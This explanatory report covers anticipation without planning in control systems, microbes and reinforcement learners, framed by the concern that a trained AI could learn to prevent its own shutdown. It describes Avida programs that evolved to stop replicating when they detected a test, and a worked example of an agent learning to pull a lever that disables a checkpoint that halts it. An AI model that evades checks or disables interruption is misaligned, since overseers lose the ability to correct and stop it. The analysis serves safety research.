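# Avoiding threats without planning: what evolution and reinforcement learning can build into a system in advance

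## How does being prepared for a threat differ from reacting to it or planning against it?

Preemptive behaviour is action that a system takes before a disturbance occurs and that makes the disturbance less likely or less harmful. People often do this by thinking ahead, as when they hear a storm forecast and board up the windows. Many organisms and some machines do it without thinking ahead. Natural selection or training has already favoured the right response, and the system produces it in the usual circumstances without predicting the danger. Biologists study such behaviour in living things, and control engineers study it in regulators. It also occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It matters for AI safety there because a trained system might come to stop its operators from switching it off without having reasoned about the off switch.

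### Four ways to meet a disturbance

A system can withstand a threat to its required condition in several ways. A ball at the bottom of a bowl does so passively, rolling back when pushed without anything having to detect the push. A thermostat works by feedback, switching the heating on after it measures a temperature below the setting. A chess program searches ahead through its possible moves and the replies to them, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best outcome, so it can bring its king to safety several moves before an attack would land. Some animals fatten when the days shorten. The change in day length alters their appetite and metabolism while food is still plentiful and the weather mild, so they are carrying a reserve by the time snow covers the ground.

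The animal that fattens before winter doesn't fit on the scale suggested by the first three cases, which runs from passive stability through feedback to planning. Fattening takes effort and depends on detecting something, so it isn't passive stability. The animal is neither cold nor starving when it starts, so feedback would have no error to correct. It also doesn't need to compare possible futures. An animal born in spring can fatten in its first autumn, before it has seen a winter, because its ancestors' survival shaped the response.

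*Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001, Principia Cybernetica Web) uses the example of heating a room in cold weather. Good insulation reduces swings in the indoor temperature but can't keep the room warmer than the average temperature outside. A thermostat corrects the indoor temperature after it drops. With an outdoor sensor, the heating can start when the temperature outside falls, before the room has cooled. Control engineers call this feedforward. An animal that lays down fat in response to day length combines feedforward with buffering. Day length is the early signal, and the fat is a buffer like the insulation.

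Heylighen and Joslyn rightly say that feedforward requires the capacity to anticipate what a disturbance will do, but the device itself need not have that capacity. An engineer who understands that cold outside leads to cold inside can wire an outdoor temperature sensor to the heater. The finished circuit needs only a threshold and a switch, because the engineer anticipated the effect of the cold when designing it.

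In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, argued that a regulator that works from errors can only partly succeed. Such a regulator detects a disturbance only through the variable it is protecting, such as body temperature. If it held that variable perfectly constant, the variable would carry no trace of the disturbance and the regulator would have nothing to respond to. Feedback is still very useful where harm comes in degrees. In Ashby's example, a land animal passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, so it can respond while the dehydration is mild and keep it from becoming severe.

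Some threats produce no small error that could be corrected before serious harm occurs. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a gun pointed at someone, where waiting until the bullet touches the skin would be too late. *Ashby Ch 12*, a web summary of Ashby's chapter, describes a mouse that reaches its hole because it reacts to the cat's approach rather than to its claws. Feedback fails for a different reason in winter. Hunger comes on gradually, but by the time it comes, the food that would correct it is gone.

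Acting on a cue can cause errors because the cue can mislead. If someone lights the oven on a cold evening, the outdoor sensor still turns up the heating, and the room overheats. No sensor detects every disturbance, so a regulator that used only feedforward would accumulate errors. Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that only feedback can stop this accumulation.

### What the scale measures

The scale from stability to planning is useful, and Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* states it most clearly. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it still ends at the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed. But if someone puts up a barrier halfway down, the ball stops there.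 A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. The system with the robot recovers from a wider range of disturbances, and Flint takes this as evidence that robustness varies continuously, with no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that do not.

The web text *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts at a definition include any system with an attractor, while most people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive. Such a broad definition is useful here because it covers a ball, an animal and a program in the same terms. However, robustness describes results and leaves the mechanism open. If the target set is all the states in which the animal is alive in spring, fattening widens the basin because the animal can now reach spring through harder winters. An animal that stored the same reserve after thinking carefully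 about January would be exactly as robust.

They would behave differently under other disturbances, for instance if short days no longer signalled the same thing. More machinery also does not make a system more robust to every disturbance. Flint points out that adding the robot introduces weak points that the ball alone does not have. A single altered bit in the robot's memory could leave it inert, and a flipped sign in its code could make it push the ball uphill. It is therefore better to ask what each system can withstand, and separately how it does so, than to rank systems on a single scale.

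### The terms of reinforcement learning

A simulated forager that has to survive a year can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. At each step it receives a *state*, a description of its situation, perhaps the day length and its current store of fat. It takes an *action*, to eat or to rest, and then gets a *reward*, a number that scores what has just happened. Foraging hard might score minus 5 for the effort, and starving minus 100. The forager's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, after which the environment resets and the forager begins another year.

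The learner's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and designers usually apply *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and each later one shrinks by a further factor of γ. The choice of γ decides how heavily a distant threat weighs on the present. If starvation lies ten steps off and γ is 0.9, the penalty of 100 counts for about 35 now, far more than the 5 that foraging costs. If γ is 0.5 it counts for about 0.1. A forager with that setting gets the better score by resting in autumn and starving in winter.

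An *action value*, written Q(s, a), is a learned estimate of the total reward that follows taking action a in state s. A forager with one value for eating and another for resting can just take the action with the higher value.

A *model-free learner* adjusts its policy or its action values from the rewards it experiences, without an explicit model of how the world changes. The forager starves in some simulated years and survives in others, and over many years the value of eating on short days rises above the value of resting. A model-based method adds a *world model*, an internal structure that lets the system predict what follows from its actions, for example that short days lead to snow and snow leads to bare shelves. The designer may supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the system may learn it. According to the University of Tübingen's *Cognitive Modeling*, learning to predict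 should be faster than learning from reward, because each new observation provides a check on the last prediction.

A forager with a world model can do *run-time planning*, which means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the results of several actions at the moment of choice, but it doesn't have to. *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior* (Butz, Sigaud and colleagues, 2007) describes Dyna-Q, a method that uses its model to try out imaginary actions and update its reward estimates from them. These actions need not relate to the learner's current situation, and when it has to act, it can look up its stored estimates just as a model-free learner does. The terms "model-based" and "model-free" describe how a system learns, so they don't establish whether it plans when it chooses an action.

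### Paying for the answer in advance

A system that does its working-out beforehand is making a trade, and the name for the trade is amortization. The word generally means spreading out a cost. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, applies it to the cost of computation, for settings in which a system has to solve many similar problems. Each has the form

y*(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x)

Here x is the context, y is a candidate answer, f measures how bad that answer is in that context, and y*(x) is an answer that minimizes f. In a control problem, x is the state, y is the action, and f is the negative of the action value, so y*(x) is an action with the highest value in that state.

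One way to get y*(x) is direct optimization, which searches for the best answer each time a context arrives, as the chess program does. The other is to train a model, ŷ_θ(x), on many contexts, adjusting its internal numbers θ until it produces a good answer directly from the context. Amos calls such a model fully amortized if it doesn't use the cost function f when it answers. A learned policy in reinforcement learning is typically fully amortized. It takes in the state and outputs an action without comparing alternatives.

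Amortization can save a lot of computation. Amos reports a test with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Finding good codes for a batch of 1,024 images from scratch took 8 seconds. The trained model produced codes of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds, about 20,000 times faster. Amortization helps only with repeated use, because if training takes C units of computation and each use then saves s, it takes C/s uses to make up for the training. Amortization also makes the response to a threat faster. A mouse that had to search through possible escapes while the cat crossed the floor would often finish too late.

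A trained response takes little computation, like a table lookup, but a table has entries only for the states that training visited. A neural network also responds to states between and beyond those, and the quality of its response depends on how well training prepared it. A direct optimizer with a correct model can handle an unfamiliar position by searching longer, which a fully amortized one cannot do. Amos writes that amortized models tend to work best where the solutions are predictable and the range of contexts is not too wide. Winter, which follows short days every year, is among the most predictable threats.

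Many systems combine preparation with planning. Amos describes semi-amortized models, which use the cost function while running, often to improve a learned first guess over several steps. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, used trained networks to propose moves and judge positions, and combined them with a tree search. A system can also combine the two at different stages. In one of Amos's examples, a model-based method produced the controller for a simulated humanoid. The world model was used during training, and afterwards only a policy that maps states to movements remained.

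This report uses *amortized anticipation* to mean behaviour that forestalls a future threat because earlier selection or learning favoured it, without any prediction of the threat at the moment of acting. An animal that fattens before winter is an example, although the borrowed word "amortized" fits it imperfectly. Amos's trained models approximate the solution to a problem that somebody wrote down, whereas fattening evolved without a specified problem, as thin animals died in earlier winters. The resulting response worked often enough, but it may be some way from the best one.

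### Kinds of anticipation, and a test

Butz and colleagues sort anticipatory systems into four classes. In *implicit* anticipation, evolution or a designer has produced a control program that only reacts, but reacts so well that the system seems to foresee what is coming. It has no explicit knowledge of future consequences. In *payoff* anticipation, the system predicts how much reward each available action will bring and chooses on that basis. In *sensory* anticipation, predictions support perception, as when the brain compares the sensation it expected from a movement with the one that arrives. In *state* anticipation, which includes planning, the system uses predictions of future situations to make its decisions.

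The animal's fattening is implicit anticipation. The model-free forager is harder to classify. Butz and colleagues put model-free reinforcement learning under payoff anticipation, which they count as explicit, and a learner with action values does hold a kind of forecast. But those values predict only reward, not the disturbance that affects it. A low value for resting in autumn could result from snow, a wolf or a disease, and the learner can't tell which from the value alone. A learner that keeps only a policy and no values lacks even this forecast, so by the same definitions its anticipation is implicit, like the animal's.

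A system can also predict a threat without planning against it. Butz and colleagues describe a system that simulates only what will happen if it carries on as usual, and takes preventive action if the result looks bad. Because it never compares several courses of action, it needs much less computation than a full search.

An older view, held by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, is that anticipation requires a predictive model by definition. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, calls this kind of definition standard but abandons it, proposing that anticipation can result from canalization, in which the organization of a system's parts channels its behaviour. This would explain anticipatory behaviour in animals that we would not credit with internal models of themselves. Part of the disagreement is over the word "model". If any structure that links a cue to the right response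 is a model of the link between cue and threat, then so is the wire from the outdoor sensor to the heater, and the requirement excludes almost nothing. On a stricter and more useful reading, a system predicts a disturbance if it contains a state that stands for the coming disturbance, separate from the cue, and its action depends on that state.

On that reading, we can tell preparation from reaction and from planning by asking whether the system acts before the disturbance and whether anything inside it predicts the disturbance when it acts.

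| System | Acts before the disturbance? | Predicts the disturbance when it acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Animal that fattens on short days | Yes | No |
| Model-free forager | Yes | No, though it may predict reward |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |

It is easier to observe whether a system acts before a threat arrives than whether it predicts the threat. Butz and colleagues warn that behaviour alone often cannot show whether a system is simulating the future now or drawing on simulations it ran earlier. Knowing how the system learned is not enough either, since a network trained by model-free methods may still come to plan internally. Breaking the link between cue and threat helps. For example, an experimenter could keep an animal that fattens before winter in a warm barn with unlimited feed, and shorten its days with a lamp on a timer. If day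 length alone drives the fattening, the animal will still fatten, whereas a planner that knew about the barn would have no reason to.

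## How does natural selection prepare organisms for dangers they have never met?

Natural selection can prepare an animal for its first winter without foresight. It starts with a cue, such as shortening days, that regularly comes before a danger. Individuals differ in how they respond to the cue, and their offspring inherit these differences. A difference may begin with a chance mutation, such as one that makes a gene for storing fat slightly more active when days are short. Carriers of the mutation survive the winter a little more often, so they make up a larger share of the next generation. After enough winters, nearly every individual responds to the cue this way. No individual has to learn the response, because the survivors are born with it.

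### When preparing pays

Preparing has a cost, and the organism pays it whether or not the danger follows. Let c be that cost, p the chance that the danger follows the cue, and L the loss that preparing averts, with c and L in the same units, such as calories or offspring. Each time the cue appears, an individual that responds pays c. An individual that ignores the cue loses L in a fraction p of cases and otherwise nothing, which averages p × L. Responding is therefore better when

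p × L > c

If the cue appears n times in a lifetime, organisms that respond to it gain n(p × L − c) over those that ignore it. A rare cue doesn't change which habit is better, but it makes the difference small, so selection for the response is weak.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the condition to an animal that hears a noise and might run from a lion. Running uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run from any noise that has more than a 1 percent chance of being a lion. If it hears a hundred noises that each have a 2 percent chance, it uses 10,000 calories by running from all of them and loses the equivalent of 20,000 on average by ignoring them. It should therefore run every time, even though about 98 of the hundred alarms will be false. Nesse uses this reasoning to explain why panic attacks and other bodily defences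 so often start when nothing is wrong. His example assumes that running gives complete protection. If the lion still caught half the animals that ran, L would fall to 5,000 and the threshold would rise to 2 percent.

The same arithmetic shows when an organism needs a cue at all. Let p₀ be the chance of the danger when the cue is absent. If p₀ × L is also greater than c, the organism does best by staying protected all the time. A response that depends on the cue has the advantage only where

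p₀ × L < c < p × L

An animal that stayed fat all year would be ready for winter too, but it would carry the extra weight through every summer.

Comparing average losses can give the wrong answer when a danger strikes a whole lineage at once. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) models organisms that can switch to a protected state when a signal warns of stress. A lineage's long-run growth depends on the product of its growth in successive generations, so a single generation without survivors ends it. Suppose that unprotected individuals leave two offspring in good conditions and none under stress, that protected ones leave one either way, and that stress follows 30 percent of signals. Protection then gives up one offspring to avert a loss of two. Since p × L is only 0.6, less than the one offspring given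 up, the simple condition favours ignoring the signal. But a lineage that always ignored it would die out the first time stress followed. If every member always responded, the lineage would only hold its numbers in generations when the signal appeared. If each member responded with a 60 percent chance, the lineage would grow by a long-run average of about 9 percent in each of those generations. In the paper's model, the best probability of responding rises as the signal becomes more reliable.

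### Bacteria and yeast that prepare

Bacteria have no neurons and can go through hundreds of generations in a few months, so researchers can use them to study how such responses evolve and disappear. As the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* travels through a mammal's intestine, it meets lactose near the start and maltose about three hours later, according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that the bacterium's gene regulation matches this order. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting both sugars, while maltose switches on only the genes for digesting maltose. Bacteria that had already met lactose also did better when they moved to maltose.

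*Biological Prescience* attributes the benefit to timing, because the enzymes for maltose are already present when the maltose arrives. It adds that Mitchell and colleagues did not directly measure the time saved. Maltose is food rather than a danger, so here L is the growth a bacterium would lose while waiting for its enzymes.

Mitchell and colleagues compare the response to Pavlov's conditioning, in which a dog learns to salivate at a bell that regularly precedes food. The Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* presents natural selection as a possible "teacher" of single-celled organisms. The results are more alike than the processes, because Pavlov's dog learned its association during its own life, whereas a bacterium that has never met either sugar inherits the link between them.

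Domesticated yeast meets a series of stresses as fermentation proceeds. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes earlier work in which stresses typical of the early stages made the yeast resistant to later ones, but later stresses did not make it resistant to early ones. *Candida albicans*, a yeast that can infect human blood, has a related response to glucose, which is plentiful there. *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance* describes how glucose makes this yeast more resistant to oxidizing chemicals of the kind that immune cells use against it.

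*Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* considers a rival explanation for cross-protection between stresses and finds it insufficient. Two stresses may cause the same damage inside the cell, so that any defence against one also works against the other. Heat, for example, raises the level of reactive oxygen compounds in cells, which could by itself explain why heat switches on defences against oxidation. The paper's counterexample is *C. albicans*, in which heat does not switch on those defences.

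One-way protection is also not decisive evidence that evolution has responded to the order of events. In *Yeast Adapts to a Changing Stressful Environment by Evolving Cross-Protection and Anticipatory Gene Regulation*, Dhar and colleagues evolved yeast in repeated cycles of salt stress and oxidative stress. Each stress both preceded and followed the other, yet the yeast evolved so that oxidative stress protected them against salt, but not the reverse. Some of the asymmetry must therefore come from how the cell's defences work rather than from the order of the stresses.

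Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, studied another regular sequence. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, the temperature around it jumps from below 30°C to 37°C. Oxygen falls later, as the bacterium moves down into the gut, so warmth could serve as an early sign of low oxygen. The researchers warmed bacteria from 25°C to 37°C while keeping oxygen plentiful, and measured gene activity across the genome.

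The warmed bacteria turned down genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up genes for an enzyme complex that they normally use when oxygen is scarce. Across the whole genome, the response to warming resembled the response to a loss of oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39. The responses to ultraviolet light and osmotic stress had correlations of only −0.06 and 0.11 with the response to low oxygen, so a general stress response is unlikely to explain the resemblance. As in the example of the warm barn, the bacteria prepared for the condition that normally follows the cue, even though it did not occur.

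### Making and breaking the link in the laboratory

The chemistry of the cell might still force the responses to warmth and low oxygen to occur together. Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested this by reversing the natural pattern. They evolved *E. coli* in a vessel where oxygen rose and fell 40 minutes after the temperature did. They varied the length of each phase at random so that the bacteria could not adapt to a fixed rhythm. The old response was now harmful because it reduced aerobic respiration just before oxygen became plentiful.

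In fewer than a hundred generations, the population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than half. The link between the two responses also weakened. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the responses to warmth and to low oxygen was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. After 44 minutes, it was 0.39 in the original strain and 0.06 in the evolved one. Selection could hardly have separated the responses so quickly if the cell's chemistry had required them to occur together. It is less certain that the gut first linked them, and the researchers acknowledge that some other pattern in the wild could have done so.

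Mitchell and colleagues repeatedly exposed *E. coli* to lactose with no maltose afterward, and the evolved strains lost the early response to maltose. According to National Geographic's *Microcosm Week*, the experiment lasted 500 generations. In the condition, p had fallen to zero and only c remained. Random mutations would probably have eroded a useless but harmless response more slowly, so its loss suggests that making the unneeded enzymes reduced the bacteria's fitness.

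Other researchers have evolved new links between a cue and a later danger from scratch, which is stronger evidence because they know the population's whole history. *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) reports an experiment in which yeast repeatedly met caffeine, at a harmless dose, and then a toxin called 5-FOA. Within 50 to 150 generations, the yeast had evolved to prepare for the toxin when they met caffeine. Yeast can also become permanently resistant to 5-FOA through mutations that leave them unable to make uracil, a compound they need. The researchers therefore made the yeast grow at intervals without a supply of uracil, which weeded out those mutants and in effect favored only yeast that responded to the cue.

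Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, began with a mathematical model of a cell that can make a protective protein early. If the protein breaks down quickly, most of it is gone before the danger arrives and the effort is wasted. In the model, early production was beneficial when the protein lasted long enough, and a larger benefit from the protein widened the range of lifetimes for which this was true. The researchers therefore chose a harmful second condition for their experiment. They switched the bacteria between a sugar, rhamnose, and paraquat, a toxin that causes oxidative damage, every 12 hours for about 850 generations.

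At 300 generations, earlier exposure to rhamnose gave the bacteria no advantage against paraquat. By 600 generations it helped two of the three populations, and by 850 it helped all three. Control populations that had been exposed to only rhamnose or only paraquat showed no such advantage. The growth data are fairly weak, because there were only three populations and the paper marks differences with p-values as high as 0.15, well above the usual limit of 0.05. The gene activity data are firmer evidence. In all three alternating populations, rhamnose switched on a gene that controls the defence against oxidative damage, which it did not do in the ancestor or any control. Mahilkar and colleagues could not work out how the sugar came to have this effect. They found no mutations in the genes that regulate rhamnose use or the oxidative defence, although each population had acquired mutations elsewhere,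 some in genes that influence many others.

### Inborn avoidance and tame islands

Inborn responses to predators follow the same logic, with higher stakes. In 1975 the ornithologist Susan Smith reported on turquoise-browed motmots, Central American birds, that she had reared by hand and that had no experience of snakes. The birds avoided wooden rods painted with yellow and red rings, a pattern like that of venomous coral snakes, but readily attacked rods with green and blue rings or with lengthwise yellow and red stripes. A motmot that pecks at a coral snake may die, while one that avoids a harmless snake only misses a meal, so L is very large and c is small. The condition then favours avoidance even if many ringed snakes are harmless.

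On islands without predators, p falls towards zero, but an animal that flees still loses feeding time and energy. In the Galápagos in 1835, Charles Darwin met birds so tame that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. Selection can remove wariness because it does more harm than good, as it seems to have removed the early response to maltose. Wariness can also fade because selection no longer weeds out the mutations that weaken it. Island tameness is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments, since many animals also learn fear during their lives and an island animal may have had nothing to learn it from. Whatever its cause, tameness makes island animals easy prey when people bring in cats and rats.

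### Digital organisms that stopped copying themselves

Evolution by selection requires copying, variation and differences in success, all of which can exist in software. In the Avida system, short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, and those that perform certain tasks run their code faster and so copy themselves sooner. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop such programs from evolving faster replication. He wanted to study how they withstand harmful mutations, and improvements in speed would have confused the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

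Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, then replicated quickly in the main environment. The fixed inputs served as a cue for the danger of elimination. Halting in the test barely reduced an organism's reproduction, because only copies made outside the test added to the population. The organisms could not have learned the response from being eliminated, since an eliminated organism leaves no copies.

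Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one, which removed the cue. This helped, but replication rates still improved. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of replicating slowly enough to pass the test, and it could still replicate faster on some occasions later. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent as the main population ran, and eliminated any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

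This is a researcher's report of an incident, not a controlled experiment. Lehman and colleagues invited people in the field to send first-hand accounts and chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection favours surprising outcomes and cannot show how common they are. The account does not include the number of runs or a comparison population. Ofria's repairs are a rough check on his explanation, because the organisms' behaviour changed when he changed the inputs. The case also raises the possibility that selection among machine learners favours similar behaviour.

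### Reasons that nothing represents

A behaviour can have a reason that nothing in the organism represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this a *free-floating rationale*. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest so that its foster parents will bring all their food to it, but the chick has no idea of this. The reason still explains why the behaviour exists, because cuckoos that behaved this way left more offspring. In the same sense, *E. coli* turns down respiration with oxygen when it warms up because oxygen is about to fall, and Ofria's organisms halted because fast replicators were about to be eliminated.

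Biologists can invent such reasons for almost any behavior after the fact, so a proposed reason is more convincing if it leads to a prediction that could fail. If the bacterium responds to warming because low oxygen follows, the response should weaken when low oxygen stops following, and in the laboratory it did. The loss of the maltose response under constant lactose supports its proposed reason in the same way.

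Some biologists would say that something in the organism does represent the danger. Tagkopoulos and colleagues write that evolving networks form "internal representations" of their environments, and that a microbe's gene regulation may be the "physical instantiation" of a probabilistic model. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* argues that associative learning implies a mechanism for encoding mutual information, which is how much an observer can learn about one event from another. *The cognitive cell* treats anticipation in bacteria as prediction and includes it in a broader argument that bacteria have cognition.

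The bacterium's wiring does contain information about its ancestors' environment, because it depends on which conditions followed which in their lives. A biologist could learn about those conditions by studying the wiring, and Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest inferring the structure of a microbe's habitat from its responses. But a tree's rings also contain information about past droughts, and the tree does not use them to predict the next one. To meet the stricter definition of prediction, the organism would also need a state that represents the coming danger.

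A simple evolved response does not need a model of the danger, because selection stores the result of weighing p, L and c without storing the quantities themselves. A 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 calories and a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 both give an expected loss of 100, so they favour the same response if c is the same. A system with a model of the danger could represent the chance and the loss separately, and it could stop preparing as soon as it detected that the danger would not come. *E. coli* can detect oxygen, yet it still turned down aerobic respiration when it was warmed in a vessel full of oxygen. Correcting this mistake took many generations, during which bacteria with altered regulation outgrew the rest.

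The computer simulations that Tagkopoulos and colleagues ran alongside their laboratory work are a harder case. Simulated networks of genes and proteins evolved in a world where food appeared shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. In the fittest network, the first signal started production of a protein the cell needed to harvest food and a second protein that kept the harvesting protein inactive. When the signal ended, the blocking protein decayed, and the harvesting protein became active just as the food arrived. The network therefore had an internal state that outlasted the signal and controlled the action. One could call that state either a forecast of food or a trace of the past signal. Either way, the network did not plan, because it never compared the results of different actions.

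## How does a learner without a model come to act before the threat arrives?

Natural selection prepares a population by removing the individuals that respond badly. A model-free learner can become prepared within a single training run, because its environment resets after a failure and it adjusts before trying again. It has to connect a bad outcome with a choice it made much earlier, when nothing was wrong yet. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem.

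### How a loss spreads to earlier states

One widely used solution is *temporal-difference learning*. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward that it will collect from state s onwards. After each step it calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached and γ is the discount factor. The result, δ, is the *prediction error*. It is positive if the step turned out better than the estimate and negative if it turned out worse. The learner adds a fraction α of the error, the learning rate, to V(s). Because V(s′) stands in for everything that comes later, the learner can lower its estimate for a state that merely leads to another state with a low value.

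Suppose the simulated forager rests all autumn and starves at the end of winter, which scores minus 100. It passes through three states, being thin in autumn, early winter and late winter. All its estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and there is no discounting. In the first year only the estimate for late winter changes, to minus 50, because only late winter comes directly before starvation. In the second year the estimate for early winter falls to minus 25, because early winter leads to a state that now has a low value. In the third year the estimate for autumn falls to minus 12.5. Foraging scores only minus 5, so resting in autumn already looks worse than foraging, although food is plentiful then and the forager has never gone hungry at that time of year.

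People seem to learn about pain in a similar way. In *Temporal difference models describe higher-order learning in humans*, Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues used brain imaging to study how people learn chains of cues in which each cue predicts the next and the last predicts harm. They argue that predictions of harm should be available as soon as they are reliable, and the backward spread of value makes this possible.

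### The checkpoint and the lever

Suppose an agent can walk to a goal worth 10 points, but a checkpoint on the way ends half of all episodes with a score of 0. Before setting out, the agent can pull a lever that deducts 1 point and disables the checkpoint. With no discounting, walking to the goal without pulling the lever earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average, and pulling the lever first earns 10 − 1 = 9.

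The agent starts with none of this information. It has a table of four action values. Two are for the start, where it can walk or pull the lever. The others are for going on when it reaches the working checkpoint, and for going on along the road after it has disabled the checkpoint. It updates them by the rule above, with action values in place of V. All four start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. In the first seven episodes the agent chooses between walking and the lever at random, and from the eighth it takes the action with the higher value. One possible run goes like this, with the values as they stand after each episode:

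| Episode | What happens | Start: walk | Start: pull lever | Working checkpoint: go on | Disabled checkpoint: go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks, stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Walks, reaches goal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Pulls lever, reaches goal | 0 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Walks, stopped | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Pulls lever, reaches goal | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | Walks, reaches goal | 2.5 | 1.75 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
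| 7 | Pulls lever, reaches goal | 2.5 | 4.13 | 6.25 | 8.75 |
| 8 | Pulls lever, reaches goal | 2.5 | 5.94 | 6.25 | 9.38 |

The first stop changes nothing because the agent scored 0 and its estimate was already 0, so there was no error to learn from. The success in episode 2 then raised the value of going on at the checkpoint to 5, and the stop in episode 4 halves it. This lower value affects the value of walking at the start only when the agent next walks, in episode 6. If the agent had got through in episode 4, the value at the checkpoint would have been 7.5, and the value of walking would have risen to 5 in episode 6 instead of staying at 2.5.

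The first pull lowers the lever's value to −0.5, because the penalty comes at once and the road beyond the lever still has a value of 0. Reaching the goal then raises the value of the road, and the next pull passes part of that increase back to the lever. After three pulls the lever has a value of 4.13 against 2.5 for walking, and in episode 8 the agent pulls it only because its value is higher. With more pulls its value approaches 9. If the agent also kept walking occasionally, the value of walking would fluctuate around 5. Because the learning rate is so high, a run of lucky walks could briefly raise the value of walking above that of the lever. A smaller rate would make this less likely.

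No entry in the table represents "being stopped". The value at the checkpoint is a running average of what followed, weighted towards recent episodes. It would settle near the same value if the checkpoint let every agent through and reaching the goal earned only 5 points for agents that had passed the checkpoint. The lever pull is therefore a case of amortized anticipation.

As with animals, preparing is worthwhile when p × L > c. Here p is 0.5, L is 10 and c is 1. Discounting makes the condition harder to meet, because the agent loses c when it pulls the lever and benefits only later. If the goal's reward comes n steps after the first choice, pulling the lever is better when 5γⁿ > 1. With γ at 0.9, that holds for up to 15 steps. On a longer road, an agent with the same discount factor would learn to leave the lever alone and risk the checkpoint.

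The stop in this example is an ordinary event in the environment, like a pit in the road. An interruption that overrides the agent's chosen action can affect its learning differently, depending on the algorithm.

### Reaching the same behaviour without a value table

A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In its simplest form, the agent plays a whole episode and then makes the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the total score. Let x be the probability of pulling the lever, set by an adjustable number θ through x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After an episode with a pull, the method changes θ by α × score × (1 − x). After an episode without one, it changes θ by −α × score × x. Since pulling scores 9 and walking scores 5 on average, the expected change is

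α × x(1 − x) × (9 − 5)

which is positive for any x between 0 and 1. The method never estimates what the checkpoint is worth. It credits the first choice with the score of the whole episode, so the loss doesn't have to travel back one state at a time. The disadvantage is noise. An agent that walks and gets through scores 10, more than the lever ever yields, and that episode makes walking more likely. The lever comes out ahead only over many episodes.

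Evolutionary methods change how many copies each policy has without changing the policy itself. Suppose one policy in a hundred pulls the lever and every policy leaves copies in proportion to its average score. The ratio of lever-pullers to walkers then grows by a factor of 9/5 each generation, and lever-pullers become the majority after eight generations. This result depends on the selection rule. If each policy ran only once and only the top scorers left copies, lucky walkers, with 10 points, would displace every lever-puller, with 9.

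### What every route needs

Whichever method it uses, the agent learns to pull the lever only if the checkpoint stops it, or others in its population, during training. If the checkpoint never stopped anyone, walking would be worth 10 and the agent would learn to leave the lever alone. The same can happen if the danger is rare. If the checkpoint stopped one episode in twenty, walking would be worth 9.5, still more than pulling the lever. Pulling the lever is better only when the checkpoint stops more than one episode in ten.

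The agent must also pull the lever before it has any reason to. In the example, it did so by choosing randomly in the early episodes, and in an evolving population mutation could produce the first such act. In the policy-gradient formula, the change is 0 when x is 0 and very small when x is very small. A preventive act that takes several exact steps is therefore hard to find. If disabling the checkpoint took a six-digit code, random attempts would succeed about once in a million tries.

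Success must also earn more reward than failure, and the difference must be larger than the reward the agent gives up to prevent the failure. If a stopped episode scored 10 like any other, using the lever would only lose the agent a point.

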